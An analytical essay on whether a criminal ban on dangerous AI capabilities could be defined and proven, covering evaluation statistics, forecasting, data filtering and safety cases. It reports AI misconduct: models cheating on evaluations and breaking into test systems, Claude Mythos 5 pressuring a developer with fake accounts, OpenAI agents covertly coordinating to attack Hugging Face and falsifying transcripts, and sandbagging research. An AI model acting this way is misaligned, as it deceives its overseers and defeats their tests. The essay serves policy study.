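A dispute in 2022 showed that the rules did not make clear which parent strain a modified virus should be compared with. Researchers at Boston University had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus killed 80% of the mice they infected. Omicron alone killed none, which suggested that the researchers had made a virus more dangerous. The original strain killed all the mice infected with it, so the university argued that they had made a virus less dangerous. Both descriptions were accurate. The imagined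 London laboratory whose coding model learned to hack would face the same dispute.

The government has kept rewriting the definition. A wider policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. The order covers research that could have serious consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. Because of the word "achieve", it also covers results that nobody expected. The presumption of risk in ControlAI's draft has a similar effect.

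Virologists who misjudge an experiment mostly risk losing their grants, for up to five years under the 2025 order. That is serious for a career, but reviewers can be cautious because a researcher they turn down has to run a different experiment, not go to prison. Reviewers can also draw on decades of research into how viruses spread and cause disease, while forecasts of what an AI model will be able to do have much less research behind them.

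### Measuring against the best models

The European Union's AI Act compares models with other models rather than with people. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the technology improves, so the legislature does not need to keep amending the definition.

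Read strictly, though, the definition of high-impact capabilities covers only the leading models. If the Epoch Capabilities Index were the measure, GPT-6 Astra would have stopped meeting the definition when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it, even though it could still do just as much harm.

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, and can change the threshold without a new law. Officials can use the threshold for routine cases and the definition of high-impact capabilities as grounds for adjusting it.

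A ban cannot compare each model with the others currently available, because it would always outlaw the best one, and then the next best once that was gone. But a legislature could name a model released before a certain date and prohibit anything more capable. Both sides in a trial could then run the two models on the same tasks, and nobody would have to decide what a competent topologist can do, though they would still argue about which tasks to use. The larger objection is that the line would have no particular connection to danger. It would freeze AI at whatever level it had reached when the bill passed, which would please some of the bill's supporters but not many of its possible allies.

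### How California dropped "dangerous capabilities"

An earlier version of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, separately defined "dangerous capabilities". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) records that the drafters merged this definition into that of "catastrophic risk", one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

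A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
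- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law leaves large developers to decide how capable a model must be to create such a risk. They publish their thresholds and how they test for them. This suits a disclosure law with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million, which the drafters cut from $10 million. It would suit a criminal ban poorly, since a company could avoid prosecution by setting a high threshold.

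Some of the qualifications in SB 53 are still worth copying. Its definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Exclusions like these would give a legal basis to the defence that a model added nothing new. SB 53 also counts deception as a reportable incident only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This is far narrower than the American bill's reported reference to deceiving humans.

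The drafters also dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the first recommendations may need to address capable models that are now trained with fewer.

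### The British combination

ControlAI's draft combines several of these methods. Clause 3 fixes a general definition of superintelligence, and ministers describe the precursors in regulations. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad rule with lists, but the British lists have more legal force. Inspectors mainly use the Convention's lists to decide where to look. Under the British draft, improving a listed skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, so a minister's description of hacking helps determine who can be imprisoned for life.

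The general term still covers some of what the lists miss, because under the draft, facilitating superintelligence is "not limited to" work on the listed precursors. If no minister had listed self-replication, a prosecutor could still charge a developer who worked on it, but would have to prove its connection with superintelligence directly.

Ministers' power over the lists has limits. A skill qualifies only if greater proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence, which is better guidance than "could lead to". Clause 5 also requires ministers to include four skills, among them cyberattack and human manipulation. Adding a fifth would require a vote in Parliament, but the regulations describing the first four would by default stand unless Parliament objected. That seems the wrong way round, because the wording of those descriptions will matter more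 than almost anything else in the scheme. Clause 6 was apparently meant to require a vote on new research aims too, but it refers to the wrong subsection.

British drug law requires ministers to consult an independent advisory council before they change the list of controlled drugs, though they can overrule it. The draft has no such safeguard. Under clause 13 of the draft, a minister who prescribes precautions for developers must explain to Parliament what threats they address and why they go no further than necessary, and must review that explanation at least every six months. The draft requires no similar explanation or review for its descriptions of the skills.

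Ministers can now extend the legal definition of "embryo", but Clause 3 gives them no power to update its definition. If a plainly dangerous system fell outside that definition, perhaps because it threatened the power grid but not the police or the army, ministers would have to return to Parliament or hope that the courts would read the definition broadly enough to cover it, as they did in *Quintavalle*.

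In an emergency, clause 29 lets the Home Secretary order a developer to stop a particular activity if a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, even if the developer has broken no law. The order lasts up to six months and can be renewed. It is the counterpart of the temporary order in *Touby*, but it applies to one developer at a time and can take effect without 30 days' notice. The order must name the activity and give the evidence for stopping it, so the developer would know exactly what was forbidden, which it could not know from clause 3. Ignoring the order without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison.

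## Can tests prove that a finished model has crossed the line?

Testers can give a finished model the banned task. If it succeeds without too much help, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon.

### How testers run an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 71 of these tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 50 million tokens each. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and a limit of 100 million tokens.

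A success can mislead if the model cheated. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and treats its count as a minimum because its monitoring may miss some cases. AISI set up one hacking test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside website to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. If that had worked, the model might have got credit for solving the test, although the break-in itself would have been fair evidence of hacking skill.

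A model can also succeed by luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice. In court, the defence could also read the record of a successful attempt and ask its own expert to repeat it. A failure is much harder to check, because an expert would have to work out what the testers should have tried.

### What 50 failures prove

Suppose a model fails a hacking task 50 times in a row. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^50. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

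(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

At 95% confidence, then, the model might still succeed about 6% of the time. Ruling out lower rates takes far more attempts:

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 attempts. But if someone ran it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success would be

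1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

A 1% success rate is more dangerous when a model can fail and try again. A model can try to break into a thousand company servers overnight, and one success may be enough. A plot to disable the army would probably get only one chance. As with self-replication, a ban would need to specify how many attempts count.

Long tests are also expensive to repeat. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one full-length run of The Last Ones would cost $500, and 299 runs about $150,000. A government could afford that for one model and one exercise, but ruling out a rate of 0.1% would cost ten times as much.

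These sums assume that the attempts are independent. A paediatrician wrongly assumed independence at the British trial of Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. He testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, one in 8,543, as if two deaths in the same family could not share a cause. The Royal Statistical Society protested publicly, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results.

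Fifty attempts by one model can also all fail for a single reason. If the model lacks one fact it needs, it may fail every time, but it might succeed immediately if a user supplied that fact.

### Tools, time and further training

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores on a test and what it could do with better support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, cites 2024 work by METR on certain tasks that require a model to act on its own. Better elicitation changed the results on those tasks much more than switching to a newer version of the model did.

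Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, with each of three scaffolds. The first let the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second had it plan first, and the third had it plan first and also review its own progress. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points.

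That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also came with slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but on the harder tasks Opus 4.7 gained more from it than the weaker Claude models did. Regulators therefore cannot assume that scaffolding will matter less as models improve.

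More computing time during the test helps with some tasks and hardly at all with others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual token limits with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
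| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The results on the capture-the-flag hacking tasks matter more for a ban. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how well they would have done with more. Newer models generally made better use of large token limits, so a test with a fixed limit may understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last.

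Further training can also uncover abilities that a test misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. The researchers knew what to look for because they had hidden the ability themselves. An inspector might not know, and would need the model's weights to train it further.

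In court, each side would object to the other's method. If an inspector spent a month building a software scaffold around the model before it succeeded, the defence would argue that the inspector had supplied the ability. If the company's own test found nothing, the prosecutor would argue that the company had barely tried. A law could settle much of this by fixing a budget for time, tools and further training, for example whatever a skilled team could do in a month for $1 million. The budget would be arbitrary, but both sides would know in advance what it was.

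### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as the more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each leading company did best in its family. The researchers asked the models directly, though, so the results do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or how often it acts on that.

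The evidence on unprompted awareness is more worrying. In AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which covered findings AISI published on 2 December 2026. An alignment evaluation tests what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, so the figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently 96% of the time.

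Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect of test awareness on behaviour. Readings from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says very little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

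Even experts who study the same models disagree about what test results show. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. The reason would matter under the American bill, which covers systems that display a listed trait. A model that behaved well only because it suspected a test would not display the trait until after its release.

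Awareness of being tested affects capability tests more narrowly. Recognising a test cannot give a model an ability it lacks, but it can lead the model to cheat or to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, reports that models could sandbag when told to but that AISI had found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The research predates the strongest current models, and a capability ban would give developers a reason to train models to sandbag.

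Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch people faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or less only about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this method to small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always chose B would score about 25, the same as one that knew nothing.

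AISI has also tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) notes that a model can imitate a weaker one to get past detectors that see only its answers. Inspectors with access to the weights can train the model further, or add random noise to the weights, which has recovered hidden abilities in some experiments. A prosecutor could show the jury any banned ability that either method uncovers, but finding none would not rule out that the model is hiding one.

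### Weights, product or many agents

What testers should examine depends on what the law forbids. A ban on developing or possessing a model should apply to the weights, tested without safeguards and with further training, because an employee or a thief could use them that way. A ban on releasing a model could apply to the finished product, with its safeguards and tools in place. The finished product is much easier to test, but the company can change it the following week, and customers can add their own tools.

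Those tools may come from a more capable model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which strong models wrote scaffolding for weaker ones. With this scaffolding, the weaker models performed closer to the level of much stronger models on tasks such as tracking who believes what in a story that involves deception. A product test would miss this improvement unless inspectors tried the scaffolding that was already available.

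Testing either the weights or the product one agent at a time would also have missed what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it began with a hacking evaluation on 8 July, for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents built on several models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service.

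By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give the others information.

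The calculations for repeated attempts assume that each attempt starts from scratch. At OpenAI, an agent could start from what hundreds of others had learned, so even thousands of tests of one agent could have missed a capability that the group had.

Testing a group of agents is possible but expensive. If 1,200 agents each used AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a single run would use 60 billion tokens and cost about $300,000 at the assumed price. Fifty runs would cost $15 million, and 50 failures would still not rule out a 6% success rate. The law would also need to set the number of agents. One fair choice would be the largest number that the developer runs itself or lets a customer run, since a company that launches tens of thousands of agents would have little reason to object to a test with 1,200.

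*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face that a prosecutor could cite, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's testing environment and hacked several companies. The defence could not say that the targets were unrealistic, but it could still dispute which model did what, especially where several models worked together.

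The records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A defence lawyer could easily challenge such evidence in cross-examination.

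### How sure a court must be

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. A statistician's 95% confidence differs from both standards because it describes how a method performs over many tests, not the probability that a particular model has the banned ability.

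That probability also depends on how common the ability is. Imagine that a regulator tests 100 models and that 5 of them have the ability. The test detects it in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't, perhaps because a model cheated or had seen the answers. The regulator could act on one test, or run a second test whose errors have nothing to do with the first:

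| When the regulator acts | Banned models caught (of 5) | Lawful models wrongly caught (of 95) | Chance that a caught model is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| Both tests are positive | 4.05 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Either test is positive | 4.95 | 9.3 | 35% |

(The rates are invented, and the numbers of models are averages.) A positive result on one test, with no other evidence, would not even meet the civil standard of proof. Requiring positive results on two tests would remove almost all the false accusations but miss nearly one banned model in five. Even then, a jury told only about the tests should probably acquit, because about one in 18 of the models that test positive twice would be lawful. In practice, the prosecution would also have the record of how the model succeeded, which could rule out cheating.

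Capability tests suit the prosecution's burden of proof fairly well. A prosecutor has to show that a model can do something, and repeated successes can show that. It is much harder for a developer to prove before release that a model cannot do something. If courts insist on repeated successes, the main weakness of a criminal ban is therefore likely to be missed violations. A developer would usually be acquitted if the model hid its ability or needed a better scaffold than the testers used.

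Disputes between experts also make it harder to secure a conviction. A jury convicted Angela Cannings of murdering two of her babies, but she won her appeal in 2003 after experts disagreed about whether the deaths could have been natural. The Court of Appeal warned that a conviction will often be unsafe when it depends almost entirely on a serious disagreement between reputable experts. It later clarified that such a disagreement does not automatically end a prosecution, particularly where there is other evidence. In an AI case, that evidence might be the company's own messages about what its model could do.

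A dispute over Anthropic's policy in November 2026 suggests how such a case might go. The company said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside a METR report on the company and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

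METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A court could order the company to produce that evidence and could review it in private to protect trade secrets. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts might still disagree after seeing it.

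A legislature that worried more about missed violations could let a civil court halt a model's use if it finds a violation more likely than not, and reserve prison for cases proved beyond reasonable doubt. A mistaken order would cost the company sales but put nobody in prison. However, halting a model's use does not remove the danger if somebody has already copied the weights.

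## How could a developer show before training that a model will stay under the limit?

Before training starts, there is no model to test, but a developer can forecast what the model will be able to do and take steps to keep it from gaining the banned ability. Developers can forecast very accurately how well a model will predict text, but forecasts of the particular abilities a ban would cover are much less reliable. The best-documented attempt to keep a leading model from learning to hack reduced that ability only slightly.

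### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates the computing power used in training to the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the number of operations and c is the error that no amount of computing will remove. The developer works out a, b and c from small training runs and then extends the curve.

Suppose small models trained with 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 operations reach losses of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7. The first hundredfold increase in computation cut the loss by 0.4, and the second cut it by half as much, 0.2. Another hundredfold increase, to 10^26 operations, should therefore cut it by 0.1, to 0.6. The three small runs together use about 1% of the computation of the large one.

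OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by how often it would solve the short problems in a benchmark called HumanEval. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

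The company left out the 15 hardest problems because its method worked only if every small model solved a problem at least occasionally. When the small models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. This is a serious gap for a ban, because the banned ability will usually be one that smaller models do not have.

Trends can also reverse. One task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got bigger, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict", and hoped that developers would routinely register forecasts before large training runs.

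### Why one ability is harder to forecast than loss

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so most of the surprises cancel out. An ability often depends on getting a whole chain of things right. If a break-in takes ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all ten in

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

of attempts, assuming the steps are independent. A forecaster who was wrong by only three points about the individual steps would be wrong by much more about the break-in. At 87% a step the model succeeds 25% of the time, and at 93% it succeeds 48% of the time.

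Even multiple-choice tests, which have no chain of steps, are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 8%, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 20% but the same wrong answer 25%, and so fail the question. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how both probabilities will change.

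The researchers tested this on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. In their main example, a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability against the wrong options, and it fell further when they only marked answers right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

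Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores on particular tasks closely fitted a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. An accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict task performance either, because models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently on tasks, according to earlier research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

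### The best forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have improved since GPT-4, mostly by learning when their methods are reliable. One condition is that the smaller models used to make a forecast are large enough. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts by withholding the results of the most expensive model. On the benchmark it examines, forecasts were useful only if some of the smaller models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. At that ratio, a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would first have to train a model with about 10^24, which a company able to fund the larger run could afford.

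The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the test. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks and finds larger errors on tasks where scores fluctuated more during training. A regulator who wanted reliable forecasts would pick tasks with steady scores, but those may not be the ones that test for dangerous capabilities.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a neural network to make the forecasts, reports the smallest errors. The network's average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99% over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But the network uses the model's scores from earlier in the training run, so it helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, not whether to start one.

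*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model with a given amount of pre-training could perform after other people refined it, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know. It uses scores from thousands of models to draw a curve that 98% of scores should fall under at each level of computing power. At 10^24 operations, the curve was at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

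Zhang and colleagues then checked whether newer models stayed under the old curves. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, because developers were finding better ways to train models of the same size. They compared old and new models only at levels of computing power that both groups covered, so their result is good evidence about the next model of a familiar size but little evidence about the first model of a larger size.

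These studies mainly concern exams and short exercises. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. However, its method's track record comes from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a court would have to assume that it works as well for hacking.

### How much margin a forecast needs

A developer who knows how wrong its forecasts tend to be can leave a margin. Suppose the law sets a limit of 180 on some capability index, and the developer's forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points, meaning that about two in three land within 4 points of the result. A forecast of 172 is two standard deviations below the limit, which leaves a risk of about 2% that the model will breach it. To bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a forecast of no more than

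180 − 3.09 × 4 ≈ 167.6

The answer depends heavily on the 4. If the true standard deviation is 6, the same forecasts are far riskier:

| Forecast | Risk of breaching 180 if the standard deviation is 4 | Risk if it is really 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | 16% | 25% |
| 172 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 167.6 | 0.1% | 2% |

It would be hard to prove which is right. A developer that has trained ten large models has at most ten past forecasts to show, and directly checking a 1-in-1,000 claim would take thousands. The calculation also assumes that large misses are as rare as they would be under a bell curve. A new training method could cause a large miss that ten past forecasts would not reveal.

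A strict margin would also greatly restrict what developers could train. If the law used Epoch AI's index, a developer held to a 1 in 1,000 risk of exceeding the limit could not start training a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174 and is already on sale.

A looser margin adds up across the industry. If 20 developers each trained two models a year with a 2.3% risk, the chance of at least one breach in the year would be

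1 − 0.977^40 ≈ 60%

while at 0.1% it would be about 4%. A legislature would have to choose a figure, and neither the British draft nor the published accounts of the American bill give one. A developer that went ahead with a forecast of 172 would not know whether a jury might later call 2% a "substantial" risk and the developer reckless.

### Keeping an ability out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent the ability from developing, rather than rely on a forecast alone. In data filtering, software removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training material. Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft would require developers to use "reasonable automated or systematic means" to filter out material liable to improve a precursor skill.

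Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a good test of how much filtering can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks.

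Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then measured the difference with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models on this in-house test:

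| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised K3's score by 57 points, and filtering out the security exercises lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That plays down the security exercises in the training, but the score after their removal supports the underlying point that a model that learns a great deal about programming also learns a great deal about breaking programs.

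A company that did the same thing in Britain would have filtered its data and stopped rewarding the skill, as clause 13 of ControlAI's draft requires. But its model would still be more than twice as good as the previous one at exploiting flaws, so under the draft a court would presume a substantial risk.

Moonshot instead wanted to keep freely available weights from extending what public models could do. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been on the market for at least three months. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to release, but the permitted level can rise with every new closed model.

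The comparison would also be illegal in some places. Moonshot needed a version without the filtering to learn what the filtering achieved, and that version was more dangerous. The American bill would ban possession of a system that displays a precursor characteristic, so a developer would need an exemption to test whether its precautions worked.

Controlled studies of filtering for biological and chemical weapons are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing material related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could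 still use such information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed.

Anthropic researchers reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

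(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering training data probably works better on knowledge than on skill. The details of growing a particular pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, and a model can do most jobs without them. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same understanding of software as fixing bugs. Deception and persuasion, which are also on the precursor lists, would be harder still, because people deceive and persuade each other in most novels and many emails.

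### Testing during training

A developer that cannot predict the result of a training run can test the model during the run. Training software regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which testers can examine as they would a finished model. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, including partway through a run. A law could require developers to run such tests and to stop training if a model reaches a set score.

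The stopping score has to be below the limit, because the model keeps improving between tests. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 3 points to the index, and the developer tests after each doubling. A model that scores 178 at one test could be at 181 by the next, so even with a perfect test the developer would have to stop at 177. If the test has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a risk of 1 in 1,000 requires a stop at

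177 − 3.09 × 1.5 ≈ 172.4

This is less restrictive than relying on a forecast, which had to be under 167.6 before the run could begin. Testing more often also helps, because a model tested after every 25% increase in computing power could gain only about 1 point between tests.

The tests have to continue after pre-training, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability later. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training may also fail a task that it could do after a little post-training, so testers would have to give each important checkpoint some before drawing conclusions. That adds cost and delay, though not much compared with a frontier training run.

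The post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the method can work. Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily, so a company with a legal limit of 60% on that test could have stopped training when the model scored 50%. A sudden jump in ability would be harder to catch, as would a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

Legislators must also decide what happens to a checkpoint that fails a test. The developer would naturally delete it and resume training from an earlier one, perhaps with different data. Under the American bill, though, a developer whose test reveals a listed trait already possesses an illegal system. Under clause 27 of the British draft, a minister could order the company to preserve a system as evidence, which makes sense for an investigation but would keep the dangerous weights in existence. Giving the developer a short period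 to report the result, secure the weights and wait for instructions would solve both problems.

### Safety cases

Forecasts, filters and tests each leave gaps, so someone has to judge whether they are enough together. Other dangerous industries do this with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are adequate, instead of following a prescribed list of rules.

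*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that AI advisers that have earned trust consider it safe.

Only an argument from inability helps under a capability ban. A developer with excellent monitoring, or with strong evidence that its model never misuses its skills, would still have built a model with the banned ability. A ban therefore rules out the arguments that developers will most want to use as their models become more capable. Supporters of a ban would say they intend this, because they doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence or establish that it is trustworthy.

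For the imagined limit of 180, an argument from inability might run like this:

1. Models trained with the same methods and up to a hundredth of the computing power have followed a steady curve, which puts the new model at 167.
2. The company's forecasts have been wrong by no more than 7 points in the past.
3. The training data contains little on the subjects that the index covers most heavily.
4. Testers will examine a checkpoint after every 25% increase in computing power, and the company will stop at 172.

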